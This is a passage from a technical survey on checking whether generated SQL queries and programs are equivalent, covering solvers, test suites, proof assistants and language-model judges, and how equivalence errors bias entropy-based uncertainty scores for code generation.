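Wrong verdicts of equivalence are harder to catch. VeriEQL treated the conditions `name = 'a'` and `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'` as equivalent, although a single row can distinguish them, because it models text only crudely. A verdict of "equivalent up to bound 2" can therefore be wrong even for tables with two rows. An and Rigger argue that tools should report "unknown" in such cases. When candidate queries are grouped by equivalence, an undetected error of this kind puts queries that differ into the same group.

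SQLWitness also misses some differences. An and Rigger collected 1,111 pairs from Spider and BIRD that SQLWitness, VeriEQL or a third tool had refuted. Over ten runs, SQLWitness refuted 923 of them every time and 138 some of the time, but never refuted the other 50. Of those, 11 depended on how the system breaks ties and 21 needed a rare combination of values. The remaining 18 needed a value that the generator never produces. For example, sorting by `longitude` differs from sorting by `ABS(longitude)` only if some longitude is negative. A solver can derive such a value from the formula, so An and Rigger suggest running SQLWitness first and passing the pairs it cannot refute to a slower formal tool.

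### Distilled test suites

When many queries must be checked against the same reference query, preparing databases that are good at exposing differences once and reusing them takes less computation. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) introduced this method for scoring text-to-SQL systems.

The method begins by making small changes to the reference query, one at a time, to produce variants called neighbour queries. If the reference selects people with `age >= 34` whose name contains "Alice", one neighbour uses `>`, another uses 33, another searches for "Bob", and another drops a condition. Spider's queries have 94 neighbours on average. The databases are chosen so that each neighbour returns a different result from the reference on at least one of them, which tests every part of the reference. In the example, the databases must include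 people younger than 34, older than 34 and exactly 34.

Zhong and colleagues fill the tables in foreign-key order with random numbers and strings, mixing in the constants from the reference query and close variants of them. They generate 1,000 databases per schema and check them in turn, keeping a database only if it separates the reference from a neighbour that no earlier database had separated from it. For Spider, this left an average of 42 databases per query, which together separated more than 99 per cent of the neighbours. The databases that come with the benchmark, one per schema, failed to separate about 5 per cent.

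Building the distilled suites took about a week on 16 processors. Running all the reference queries on them takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the shipped databases. For 21 text-to-SQL systems, accuracy averaged 6.5 percentage points higher on the shipped databases than on the distilled suites. For the hardest class of questions, the gap averaged 11 points.

Zhong and colleagues also examined 100 predicted queries that passed the suite but whose clauses did not match the reference, and all 100 were equivalent to it. A suite can still miss differences that appear only on rare data. A query with `age < (SELECT AVG(age) FROM dogs)` and the version with `<=` give different results only if some dog is exactly average age, and none of the random databases had such a dog.

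A suite is also built to cover only the conditions in the reference query, so it can miss conditions that appear only in the other query. If a model adds `AND age <> 77`, the method doesn't ensure that any database contains a 77-year-old. Zhong and colleagues never saw a model make such an odd mistake, but they advised checking again as developers tune their systems to the test. The limitation matters more for sampled candidates, which have no reference query. A suite for grouping them would need neighbours of every candidate and would have to be built again for each request.

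### What a search did to measured accuracy

BIRD scores a text-to-SQL system by running its queries on the database supplied with the benchmark and comparing the results with those of the reference queries. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) asked how many queries pass this test only because their results happen to match the reference's on that database. They obtained the output of ten leading systems on BIRD's 1,533 development questions. For each query that passed, their tool, also called SpotIt, searched for a database on which the query and its reference return different results.

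SpotIt extends VeriEQL with the text and date operations that BIRD's queries often use. For example, it represents a date as three integers for year, month and day, with rules for month lengths and leap years. For the top-ranked system, a version of CSC-SQL, these additions raised the share of query pairs that SpotIt could encode from 85 to 95 per cent. SpotIt searched databases with up to five rows per table and checked each counterexample by running both queries in SQLite. This confirmed between 93 and 96 per cent of the counterexamples, and the tool discarded the rest.

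Measured accuracy fell by between 9.8 and 13.5 percentage points. Klopfenstein and colleagues then tested every counterexample found for one system on the other systems' answers to the same question, which lowered scores by up to one more point. With this step, CSC-SQL dropped from 71.3 to 57.8 per cent and from first place to fourth. Duplicate rows do not explain the fall, because SpotIt, like BIRD, ignores them. Undecided pairs do not explain it either, because pairs that SpotIt could not encode or settle in time kept their pass.

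The effect was similar on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.2 to 36.3 per cent, even though SpotIt could encode only about half of the query pairs that had passed.

These figures measure agreement with the reference query, which may itself be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 counterexamples for CSC-SQL. The model's query was at fault in 26 per cent of them, the question was ambiguous in 10 per cent, and the reference query was at fault in more than half.

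One faulty reference query was supposed to find patients with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where "-" and "+-" mark normal results. It uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the string `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query wrongly keeps patients marked "+-". Another question, which was ambiguous, asked how many male patients had a certain diagnosis after tests in given years. One query counted examinations, while the other counted each patient once.

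The pattern was even stronger on the 36 questions where all ten systems wrote queries that passed BIRD's test but that SpotIt showed to differ from the reference. The reference query was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems' queries were wrong in only 2. The drop in accuracy under SpotIt is therefore a poor estimate of how many wrong queries pass BIRD's test.

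### Which counterexamples are realistic

Some of SpotIt's counterexamples could hardly occur in practice. Schemas rarely state everything that is true of the data, and a solver is free to violate any rule that nobody has written down. Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, therefore extract further constraints from the shipped databases. Their tool looks for five kinds:

- a numeric column stays within a range,
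- a column takes only certain values,
- a column has no missing values,
- one column determines another, as a country code determines a country's name, and
- one numeric column never exceeds another.

A pattern in one database may be a coincidence, so a language model, GPT-5.1, reviews each proposed constraint. It can reject the constraint or widen its range, for example by changing a patient age range of 30–60 to 0–120. Of the 6,264 constraints mined from BIRD's 11 databases, 1,916 remained after this review. SpotIt+ adds these to the formula so that the search covers only databases that satisfy them.

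The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on the shipped databases with accuracy after the two kinds of search. The SpotIt figures come from a new run by Tremante and colleagues and are about one point higher than the original ones.

| System | Shipped databases | SpotIt | SpotIt+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.3 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4 | 56.9 | 60.6 |
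| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.2 | 59.9 | 62.3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7 | 57.6 | 60.6 |
| OmniSQL | 66.9 | 55.8 | 59.3 |
| GSR | 66.5 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| CHESS | 63.6 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4 | 52.5 | 55.5 |

The added constraints reduced the drop in accuracy by between a quarter and a third for each system. Accuracy was still 6 to 9 points lower than on the shipped databases, so most of the differences do not depend on the unrealistic data that these constraints exclude.

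One counterexample that disappeared concerned a football team's average "build-up play speed". The model's query used `AVG`, which skips missing values, while the reference query divided the sum of the speeds by the number of rows. The two differ only if a speed is missing, and none is missing in the shipped database. Other counterexamples remained but became easier to read. SpotIt had filled a column of club positions with long strings of digits, while SpotIt+ used "Secretary" and "Inactive".

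Constraints can also prevent the search from finding real differences. One question asks about districts where average income exceeds 8,000. The model wrote `> 8000`, but the reference used `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which wrongly includes 8,000. Incomes in the shipped database range from 8,110 to 12,541. With that range as a constraint, the queries could not differ on any database. The language model widened the range, and the search found a district with an income of exactly 8,000.

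The review also makes equivalence depend on the language model's judgement about individual columns. In the shipped databases, every chemical bond has a type and every racing driver has a nationality. The final set of constraints kept the rule that a bond's type is never missing but dropped the same rule for a driver's nationality. For both columns, the generated query and the reference differed only in whether they counted missing values when looking for the most common entry. SpotIt+ therefore found no difference between the bond queries, but it did find a database on which the driver queries differ. Tremante and colleagues leave the final choice of constraints to the user, who knows what data the database may later hold.

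## Checking equivalence in general-purpose programming languages

SQL has a small core of operators, so a tool can model much of the language. Programs in Python, Java or C are harder to compare because they contain loops, accept inputs of almost any shape and call libraries. To check whether two such programs are equivalent, one can run them on the same inputs, explore their execution paths with a solver, look for a machine-checked proof, or ask a language model.

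### Running the programs on shared inputs

The simplest check runs every candidate on the same inputs and puts candidates with identical outputs in one class. The number of runs grows with the number of candidates, not the number of pairs. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, but testing each candidate on 300 inputs takes 3,000 runs.

Suppose two programs give different outputs on a fraction ε of inputs, where the inputs come from some fixed distribution. One random input fails to separate them with probability 1 − ε, and k independent inputs all fail with probability

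(1 − ε)^k.

If two programs differ on 1 per cent of inputs, the probability that they agree on all k random test inputs first falls below 0.05 at k = 299. A tester who sees them agree on 299 random inputs can therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that they differ on 1 per cent of inputs or more. Ruling out a difference on a fraction ε of inputs at the same confidence takes about 3/ε tests.

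The ten generated inputs that He, Sharma and David use rule out much less. If such inputs are independent random draws, agreement on all ten rules out only differences that affect about 26 per cent of inputs or more. A difference that affects 1 per cent of inputs would go undetected 90 per cent of the time. Comparing many candidates also requires more tests, because each pair is another chance to miss a difference. For 45 pairs, 677 shared inputs are enough to keep the chance of missing any 1 per cent difference below 5 per cent.

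The value of ε depends on the distribution of inputs. Consider two Python functions that decide whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def simple(y):
    return y % 4 == 0

def full(y):
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return y % 400 == 0
    return y % 4 == 0
```

The two functions differ on 3 years in every 400, such as 1900, so ε is 0.0075 if all years are equally likely, and 299 tests miss the difference about one time in ten. If the test years all lie between 1901 and 2099, ε is zero and no number of tests will distinguish them.

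Random testing is very unlikely to find a difference that occurs on only one input. In Java, whose 32-bit integers wrap around on overflow, `x >= -x` and `x >= 0` agree for every value of x except the smallest, −2³¹. Negating that value gives the same value, so the first condition is true and the second is false. A million random tests would miss the difference with probability 0.9998. A 95 per cent chance of finding it would take about 13 billion random tests, three times the number of possible inputs. A tester who always includes extreme values would find it immediately, but other rare inputs are harder to guess.

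Testing therefore mainly produces false merges. It can also produce false splits if it uses inputs that the request rules out. Suppose a user asks for the average of a non-empty list of numbers. One candidate crashes on an empty list and another returns 0, so a test with an empty list separates them even though they agree on every input the user will supply.

### Following the paths with a solver

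Symbolic execution runs a program on an unknown input and records the condition under which the program takes each path. An SMT solver then looks for an input on which two programs return different values. For the leap-year functions, there are two cases:

- If y is not divisible by 100, both functions return `y % 4 == 0`, so they agree.
- If y is divisible by 100, `simple` returns true, because 100 is a multiple of 4, and `full` returns `y % 400 == 0`. They differ if y is divisible by 100 but not by 400, and the solver can return 1900 as an example.

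If the tool adds the condition that y is between 1901 and 2099, neither case has a solution, so the functions are equivalent on that domain. Testing a sample of those years could not prove this.

Loops are harder to check. Suppose one function adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and another returns `n*(n+1)//2`. On the path that skips the loop, n is zero or negative and the first function returns 0. The solver finds that the second returns 1 for n = −2, so the functions differ if negative inputs are legal. If they are not, the functions are equivalent, but each remaining path covers only one value of n: one pass through the loop for n = 1, two for n = 2, and so on. The tool has to stop after some number of passes, and if it stops after ten, it has checked the functions only up to n = 10.

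The number of paths can also grow exponentially. A function that counts the adults in a list of 20 ages makes a separate decision for each age, which gives 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. Bounded model checking reduces this problem by unrolling each loop a fixed number of times and giving the solver a single formula that covers all the paths. The formula is much shorter than a list of paths, but the solver may still have to work through many combinations.

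Library calls are also difficult, because a symbolic tool can't follow a call into compiled code unless someone has written a description of what that code does. Some tools treat the call as an unknown function and assume only that it returns equal outputs for equal inputs. The solver may then choose outputs that the real library would never return and report a false difference. As with SQL, running both programs on the proposed input exposes this error, but it doesn't reveal a real difference that an incorrect description has hidden.

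Language models could in principle write the formal descriptions. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) tests models on translating Python programs into specifications for a model checker, but reports significant limitations.

### Checking what a compiler did

Some of the most developed equivalence checkers are built to check compilers. A compiler rewrites a program many times to make it faster, and translation validation checks each rewrite separately instead of proving that the whole compiler is correct. Alive2, the standard tool for the LLVM compiler framework, turns the code before and after a rewrite into a formula and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the rewrite is wrong.

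Alive2 checks refinement, the one-directional relation described earlier, because LLVM leaves some behaviour undefined. If the original code does something forbidden, such as dividing by zero, the new code may do anything. If the original returns an ill-defined value, which LLVM calls poison, the new code may return any value but must not do anything forbidden. In all other cases, the new code must return the same value. A tool would have to check refinement in both directions to put two programs in one equivalence class.

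*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three limits of Alive2. Its solver can run out of time on complex arithmetic. Each check covers only one integer width, such as 32 bits, so a rewrite that is correct at every width needs a separate check for each. Alive2 also unrolls loops only up to a fixed bound.

Their own tool, Trivet, has a language model write proofs for the proof assistant Lean. It pursues two approaches at once and stops when Lean accepts a result:

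- To prove a rewrite correct, an ordinary program first writes the theorem and an outline of the proof. It deals with most of the undefined cases itself and leaves gaps for the steps specific to the rewrite. The model, GPT-5.5, fills the gaps and uses Lean's error messages to correct its mistakes. It may not change the theorem.
- To prove a rewrite wrong, the model proposes specific inputs. A fixed procedure turns them into a proof that the rewrite fails, and the model gets up to five attempts.

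One test case shows how a proof can cover a loop without limiting the number of passes. The original code divides n by a, rounds down to get x, and counts how many times it can subtract b from x. The rewrite divides n by a × b directly and rounds down. With n = 47, a = 3 and b = 4, x starts at 15 and falls to 11, 7 and 3. The count is 3, which is also 47/12 rounded down. To prove that the programs are equivalent, the model has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here, the count so far plus x/b, rounded down, always equals n/(a × b), rounded down. In the example, the sum is 0 + 3, then 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. When x is smaller than b, the second term is zero, so the count must be the answer, however many passes the loop took.

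Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 rewrites, half of them correct, with a limit of two hours each.

| Rewrites | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop, one width, correct | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| No loop, one width, wrong | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| No loop, all widths, correct | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| No loop, all widths, wrong | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| With a loop, correct | 14 | 14 | Not run |
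| With a loop, wrong | 14 | 13 | Not run |

The table understates how well Alive2 does on ordinary rewrites. The researchers chose half of the 60 single-width cases because they expected them to be hard for a solver. On the 15 correct cases in the other half, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet's median was almost eight minutes. Hard cases can look simple. Alive2 ran for two hours without proving that (x/y) × y ≤ x for unsigned 32-bit integers with division rounding down, which Trivet proved in under six minutes.

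Trivet settled every rewrite except one, which replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. The loop and the product agree for all ordinary numbers. But if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the product is poison. The model did not find this input in five attempts.

Trivet handles only integer instructions, not memory or floating-point numbers. The original code may contain at most one simple loop, and the rewritten code can't contain any. Two programs a model writes independently for the same request will usually fall outside these limits.

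### Proofs for Rust refactorings

Similar restrictions apply to REM2.0, a tool for Rust presented in *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026). It moves a block of code into a new function and can then try to prove that the program still behaves the same. An existing tool, CHARON, translates both versions into a simpler language, and another, AENEAS, translates the result for the proof assistant Coq, which checks the proof of equivalence.

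REM2.0 can refactor much more code than it can verify. It produced a program that compiled in 33 of 40 test cases, which came from popular open-source projects and were chosen for their use of advanced Rust features. For the proofs, Britton and colleagues wrote 20 examples within the part of Rust that CHARON and AENEAS support. Ten were small functions, and ten imitated simple business software. The system produced complete proofs for the cases that fell within its supported subset, but these took much longer than the refactoring. Moving a block into a function leaves most of the code unchanged, so the original and refactored programs are more alike than two independently sampled candidates would usually be.

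### How well models write equivalence proofs

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested five recent models on longer programs with loops. They used two small invented languages so that the models could not rely on familiar conventions. Both languages replace symbols such as + and < with unusual ones, and the second also reverses conditions, so that a loop repeats while its condition is false. Each language had 100 pairs of programs, and every pair was equivalent.

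The proofs use relational Hoare logic, which describes how the variables of two pieces of code relate before and after they run. For example, suppose one program runs `x := x + 1` and the other runs `y := y + 2`. If y is twice x beforehand, it is still twice x afterwards. A proof divides both programs into pieces, makes a statement of this kind about each pair of pieces, and shows that what holds after one pair implies what must hold before the next. A model may leave a statement unproved as an explicit assumption, which an SMT solver then checks.

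The researchers compared these proofs with answers in ordinary language. The table shows percentages over all 200 pairs.

| Model | Correct verdict in ordinary language | Accepted proof, first attempt | Accepted proof, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 94 | Above 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 54.5 | 97.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5 | 53 | 79.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5 | 40.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 40 | About 50 |

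A correct verdict often came with an incomplete or incorrect argument. In one pair of programs that process a row of pixels, the original resets x and y to zero after each pixel, and the optimised version resets them just before the next. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its explanation assumed that x and y had the same values in both programs between pixels. In a sample run, x was 0 in one and 5 in the other. When it had to write a formal proof, Opus gave the correct relation, with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row.

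Many of Opus's failures on the first attempt were formatting errors. The checker could not read 58 of its 200 proofs, which helps explain why feedback raised its score so much. GPT-6 Luna's proofs more often had logical gaps, such as statements about two consecutive pieces of code that were each correct but did not connect to each other.

An accepted proof may also rely largely on unproved assumptions, which are left to the solver. In the first-attempt proofs that the checker accepted, these assumptions covered 16 per cent of the program statements for GPT-6.1 Sol but 94 per cent for both Luna and Qwen. The solver checks the assumptions using fixed-width integers and a limited number of passes through each loop, so a proof that relies mostly on them offers little more than a bounded check.

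Every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have received a perfect score for its verdicts. The scores therefore measure false splits but not false merges. A separate test, in which each model judged individual statements from its own proofs, gives some evidence about false merges. The models agreed with the solver 98.8 per cent of the time, but they accepted 27 of the 411 statements that the solver had shown to be false.

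### Asking a model to judge

A model judge takes two programs as input and predicts whether they are equivalent. It can compare programs in any language, including pairs that no formal tool supports, but its predictions are not guaranteed to be correct.

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs in Python, C, CUDA (a language for graphics processors) and x86-64 assembly code. Half of the pairs in each category were equivalent, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

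| Category | How the equivalent pairs arose | Best accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| C | A compiler removed code that has no effect | 68.8 |
| CUDA | A compiler organised the same calculation in two ways | 62.3 |
| x86-64 | An optimiser searched for a faster version and verified it | 84.5 |
| Python, different algorithms | Two people solved the same contest problem | 84.2 |
| Python, renamed variables | A tool changed the variable names | 91.5 |
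| Python, both changes | Different authors and renamed variables | 83.2 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall accuracy, at 78.0 per cent. On CUDA, it recognised 27.5 per cent of the equivalent pairs and 90.5 per cent of the different ones. On x86-64, the figures were 69.5 and 99.5 per cent. The lower figures for equivalent pairs reflect false splits, where the model treated large changes in structure as evidence of different behaviour.

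The score for non-equivalent CUDA programs is probably too favourable, because Li and colleagues created those pairs from unrelated calculations. In a separate example, they took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted one of the two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. If either command is missing, a thread can read data before another has finished writing it, or overwrite data that another still needs. o3-mini judged the altered program equivalent to the original whichever command was deleted, and corrected itself only after a hint about the deletion.

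*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026) studied such small changes systematically. Its benchmark, CETBench, starts with pairs of Python programs from programming contests and applies up to five edits. Each type of edit has one version that preserves behaviour and one that changes it. For example, reversing an `if` condition preserves behaviour if its two branches are also swapped, but changes it if they are left in place. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, answered correctly at the following rates, in per cent.

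| Starting pair | Before harmless edits | After harmless edits | After edits that change behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct program twice | 100 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| Two different correct programs | 57.1 | 54.8 | 92.6 |
| A correct and an incorrect program | 85.2 | 88.2 | 96.9 |
| Programs for different problems | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.1 struggled most to recognise that two different correct programs were equivalent. It missed 43 per cent of these pairs before any edits, and the edits added little to the problem. This weakness matters for grouping candidate programs, because two correct candidates for the same request often use different algorithms. The model's high score after behaviour-changing edits may partly reflect the same tendency to judge different algorithms as inequivalent. When Oza and colleagues read the models' explanations for such pairs, they found many correct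 answers with the wrong reason. The explanations cited the different algorithms and overlooked the edit that had broken one of the programs.

Later results depend strongly on the kind of program pair. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Qwen3-235B correctly judged 99.69 per cent of 4,500 pairs, each made up of a short Python program and a copy with one to five mechanical edits. The model needed to reason step by step to do so well. When the prompt contained neither an instruction to reason this way nor an example, its accuracy was 88 per cent overall and 79 per cent for pairs with five edits. A model could also reach a correct verdict without understanding the change. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7 per cent of pairs correctly but identified the edit responsible for a difference only 54.4 per cent of the time.

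Equivalence is still harder to judge when the programs were written by different people. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of contest solutions in C++, Java and Python, and o4-mini did best. When both programs were in the same language, it judged 80 to 84 per cent of pairs of correct solutions to be equivalent, and 83 to 93 per cent of pairs with one incorrect solution to be different. Results were similar when the two programs were in different languages. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini recognised fell from 83 to 54 per cent, while the share of different pairs that it wrongly accepted as equivalent rose from 6 to 33 per cent.

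Other models made almost only one kind of error. Mistral-7B labelled nearly every pair equivalent, so it would merge almost all candidates. CodeLlama-13B recognised 30 per cent of equivalent Python pairs, so it would separate many correct candidates from one another. In the experiment by Saghatchian and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano recognised 12 per cent of equivalent pairs and 99 per cent of different ones. Changing the judge can therefore change which error is more common, as well as how often errors occur.

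The same judge can also give different answers for the same pair. Sun and colleagues gave o4-mini 900 program pairs three times each, and its answers varied for 18 per cent of them. They then gave 81 pairs that it had repeatedly misjudged to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both judged 19 correctly, and both failed on 24. The researchers chose these pairs for their difficulty, so the result does not show how accurate the newer models are in general.

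Some apparent mistakes are errors in the benchmarks. Sun and colleagues label two programs equivalent if both pass all the tests for a problem, but the tests can miss a rare difference. Of the 72 failures they examined closely, 17 came from incorrect or doubtful labels. *CodeWalk* (2026) ran labelled pairs from an existing collection on newly generated tests and confirmed a difference for only 159 of the 852 pairs marked as different. In BigCloneBench, a widely used collection of similar code, most of the sampled pairs that were supposed to match gave different results.

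### False merges, false splits and cost

The methods differ in which error they tend to make and how much they cost.

| Check | What a verdict of "equivalent" covers | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test inputs | The inputs tried | False merge | 299 runs per program to rule out a 1% difference |
| Symbolic execution and bounded checking | All inputs within the limits on loops and sizes | False merge beyond the limits, or no verdict | Less than a second to hours per pair |
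| Machine-checked proof | All inputs in the tool's model of the language | No verdict, which becomes a false split if counted as a difference | About 11 minutes and $1.47 per loop-free Trivet proof |
| Model judge | Nothing guaranteed | Either, depending on the model and the pair | At least one model call per comparison |

Proofs become expensive when there are many candidates. Showing that ten candidates are all equivalent takes nine proofs, each comparing one candidate with the first. At Trivet's average for loop-free code, they would cost about $13 and take an hour and 43 minutes if run one after another. Checking refinement in the other direction as well would roughly double both figures. Refutations are cheaper and faster, at about 8 cents and a minute each, because one input is enough to show a difference.

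If a model judge labels two programs as different, a user can ask it for an input on which they behave differently and run both programs on that input. No single run can confirm a verdict of "equivalent", but running both programs on the same tests may show that it is wrong.

Bouchard and colleagues used tests in this way to check the groups that their model judge formed. For candidates from GPT-4o-mini, the least accurate of their code-generating models, all members of a group behaved alike on the tests in 96.1 per cent of 616 groups in one comparison and 93.1 per cent of 303 in another. The judge therefore rarely grouped programs that behaved differently on the tests. The tests could not measure how often it separated equivalent programs, because programs that agree on every test may still differ on another input.

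## How mistakes about equivalence change the uncertainty score

An equivalence check affects an entropy-based uncertainty score only through the share of candidates in each class. A false merge adds two shares together, which lowers the entropy, and a false split divides one share into smaller ones, which raises it.

### The direction of each mistake

Suppose a check wrongly merges two classes with shares a and b. Their contribution to the entropy changes from −a ln a − b ln b to −(a + b) ln(a + b), which is a fall of

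(a + b) × [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)], where q = a/(a + b).

The part in square brackets is the entropy of the division between the two classes. It cannot be negative, so a merge never raises the entropy. A false split reverses a merge, so it raises the entropy by the amount the same formula gives. Splitting classes one at a time can produce any finer partition, so refining a partition never lowers its entropy.

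In the running example, the ten candidates form classes of six, three and one when duplicates count and the key constraints hold. Merging the class of six with the class of three lowers the entropy by 0.573 nats, while merging it with the class of one lowers the entropy by 0.287 nats.

A merge also reduces the number of classes by one and the pairwise disagreement rate by 2ab, and it raises top-class mass or leaves it unchanged. False merges therefore make a model look too certain, and false splits make it look too uncertain. Bouchard and colleagues consider false merges the more serious mistake because they can inflate confidence in incorrect code. A false split is more likely to make a system withhold a correct program. If a check makes both mistakes on one request, the entropy can be correct even though the classes are wrong.

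### Limits from tests and proofs

Assume that everyone has agreed on the legal inputs, the observables and the comparison rule, and that every program always returns the same output for the same input. Equivalent programs then agree on every legal test, so tests can merge true classes but never split one. A correct proof of equivalence holds for every legal input, so a prover can split true classes but never merge two. Because refining a partition never lowers its entropy,

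H(tests) ≤ H(true classes) ≤ H(proofs).

If the test database in the running example has one order each for customers 1 and 2 and none for customer 3, the `DISTINCT`, `IN` and plain queries all return 1 and 2, so the test wrongly merges them. A prover that isn't given the key constraints makes the opposite mistake and leaves the `DISTINCT` and `IN` queries in separate classes.

| Check | Class sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) |
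|---|---|---|
| Database on which nobody ordered twice | 9, 1 | 0.325 |
| Perfect check | 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 |
| Prover without the key constraints | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.314 |

Adding a second order by customer 1 to the database separates the plain query from the other two and raises the lower limit to 0.898. Giving the prover the key constraints lowers the upper limit to 0.898. The limits now meet, so the entropy of these candidates is known exactly, even though no algorithm can decide equivalence in general.

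A system can sometimes decide whether to answer before the upper and lower limits on the entropy meet. If it answers whenever the entropy is below 1.5 nats, it can answer immediately, because the upper limit is 1.314. With a threshold of 1.0, it would first have to determine whether more pairs of programs are equivalent.

Both limits apply to the ten candidates, not the model's full distribution of programs. If the model's programs fall into three equivalence classes with true shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy of ten random candidates is on average about 0.1 nats too low, even with a perfect equivalence check.

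### What breaks the limits

The lower limit fails if tests separate equivalent programs, which can happen when programs behave randomly. For example, a program that shuffles a list can return different orders on two runs, so a test may put two identical copies in different classes.

Illegal inputs can also raise the entropy, by separating programs that agree on every legal input. In a LeetCode task described by He, Sharma and David, a program replaces every digit of each number with that number's largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555, and then adds up the results. Eight of ten candidates pick the largest character in the number's text. The other two first convert each character to a digit, so they crash on a minus sign. The two groups differed on only one of the ten generated inputs, a negative number. LeetCode sets the task for positive integers, on which all ten candidates agree, so the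 entropy should be zero, but the illegal input raises it to 0.50.

The upper limit fails if a prover's model of the language is wrong, because the prover can then merge programs that behave differently when run. For example, SeQLean's theorem about the regression line equates a formula with an average, but the formula can return NULL in a real database.

The two checks must also use the same definition of equivalence. SeQLean ignores duplicate rows, so with the key constraints it could put nine of the ten queries in one class. That would give an "upper limit" of 0.325. If duplicates count, a test database with a repeat order gives a lower limit of 0.898. A lower limit above the upper limit is a sign that the definitions differ or that one of the checks is wrong.

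### When pairwise verdicts conflict

Grouping programs by their recorded outputs on a fixed set of inputs always gives consistent classes, because if program A's outputs match B's and B's match C's, then A's also match C's. When each pair is judged separately, for example by a model, the judgments may treat A as equivalent to B and B as equivalent to C, but not A as equivalent to C.

Suppose a judge correctly labels the `DISTINCT` and `IN` queries equivalent and the plain and `IN` queries different. But it misses the duplicate rows when comparing the plain and `DISTINCT` queries, and wrongly labels them equivalent. Bouchard and colleagues compare each new candidate with one representative of each existing class, so the resulting classes depend on which query comes first.

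| First query | Resulting classes | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| `DISTINCT` | All three queries together | 0.325 |
| `IN` | `DISTINCT` with `IN`, plain separate | 0.898 |
| Plain | `DISTINCT` with plain, `IN` separate | 0.898 |

In the last row, the entropy is correct but the classes are not.

Sharma and David instead enforce transitivity by putting all programs linked by a chain of positive verdicts in one class. This gives 0.325 here regardless of the order, but a single false positive can merge two large classes.

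Bouchard and colleagues measured the effect of order by shuffling the candidates ten times for 100 problems in each of four combinations of model and language. The AUROC of entropy varied by 0.02 to 0.05 between runs. Another score, the share of candidates judged equivalent to the displayed program, varied by 0.02 to 0.06 even though it doesn't depend on order. Much of the variation may therefore come from the judge giving different verdicts on the same pair of programs.

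### How five methods form their classes

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, group programs by their outputs on inputs that a model writes. The table compares their method with four others.

| Method | Candidates per request | Equivalence check | A rule that affects the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and David | 5 | Symbolic execution, up to 10 seconds per pair | If the tool finds no difference in time, the programs share a class |
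| Bouchard and colleagues | 11 | Model judge | For Python and Java, the judge may ignore minor differences on edge cases |
| Ravuri and Amarasinghe | 100 | Inputs written by a model | Outputs must match exactly, even if a task has several right answers |
| He, Sharma and David | 10 | Ten generated inputs | Programs that fail with the same error on an input match on it |
| Ren and colleagues | 100 | Up to 20 inputs, some at boundary values | Programs that both time out on an input do not match on it |

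Sharma and David's symbolic execution tool searches for an input on which two programs behave differently, and they treat a failed search as agreement. The tool is therefore more likely to group programs that behave differently than to separate equivalent ones. Ravuri and Amarasinghe object that symbolic execution creates too many classes, because a loop and a recursive function pass through different states even when they return the same results. That would be a problem for a method that compared those states directly, which this tool does not do.

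### Token probabilities add little

Sharma and David compared weighting the candidates by the model's length-adjusted probabilities with weighting them equally. On easy problems, the correlation between GPT-3.5's uncertainty score and the share of tests passed was −0.56 with probability weights and −0.51 with equal weights. For CodeGen, the weaker model, equal weights did better, with −0.31 against −0.24.

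Bouchard and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model judge. Weighting the classes by probability lowered the AUROC of entropy in 12 of 15 combinations of model and language. The largest drop was from 0.775 to 0.624, for SQL written by GPT-4o. Counting candidates is therefore usually at least as good as weighting by probability.

Sharma and David's formula omits the factor p, which makes the score more sensitive to small classes. If one of five equally weighted candidates is moved from the shared class into its own, their score rises from 0 to 1.83, while semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.50.

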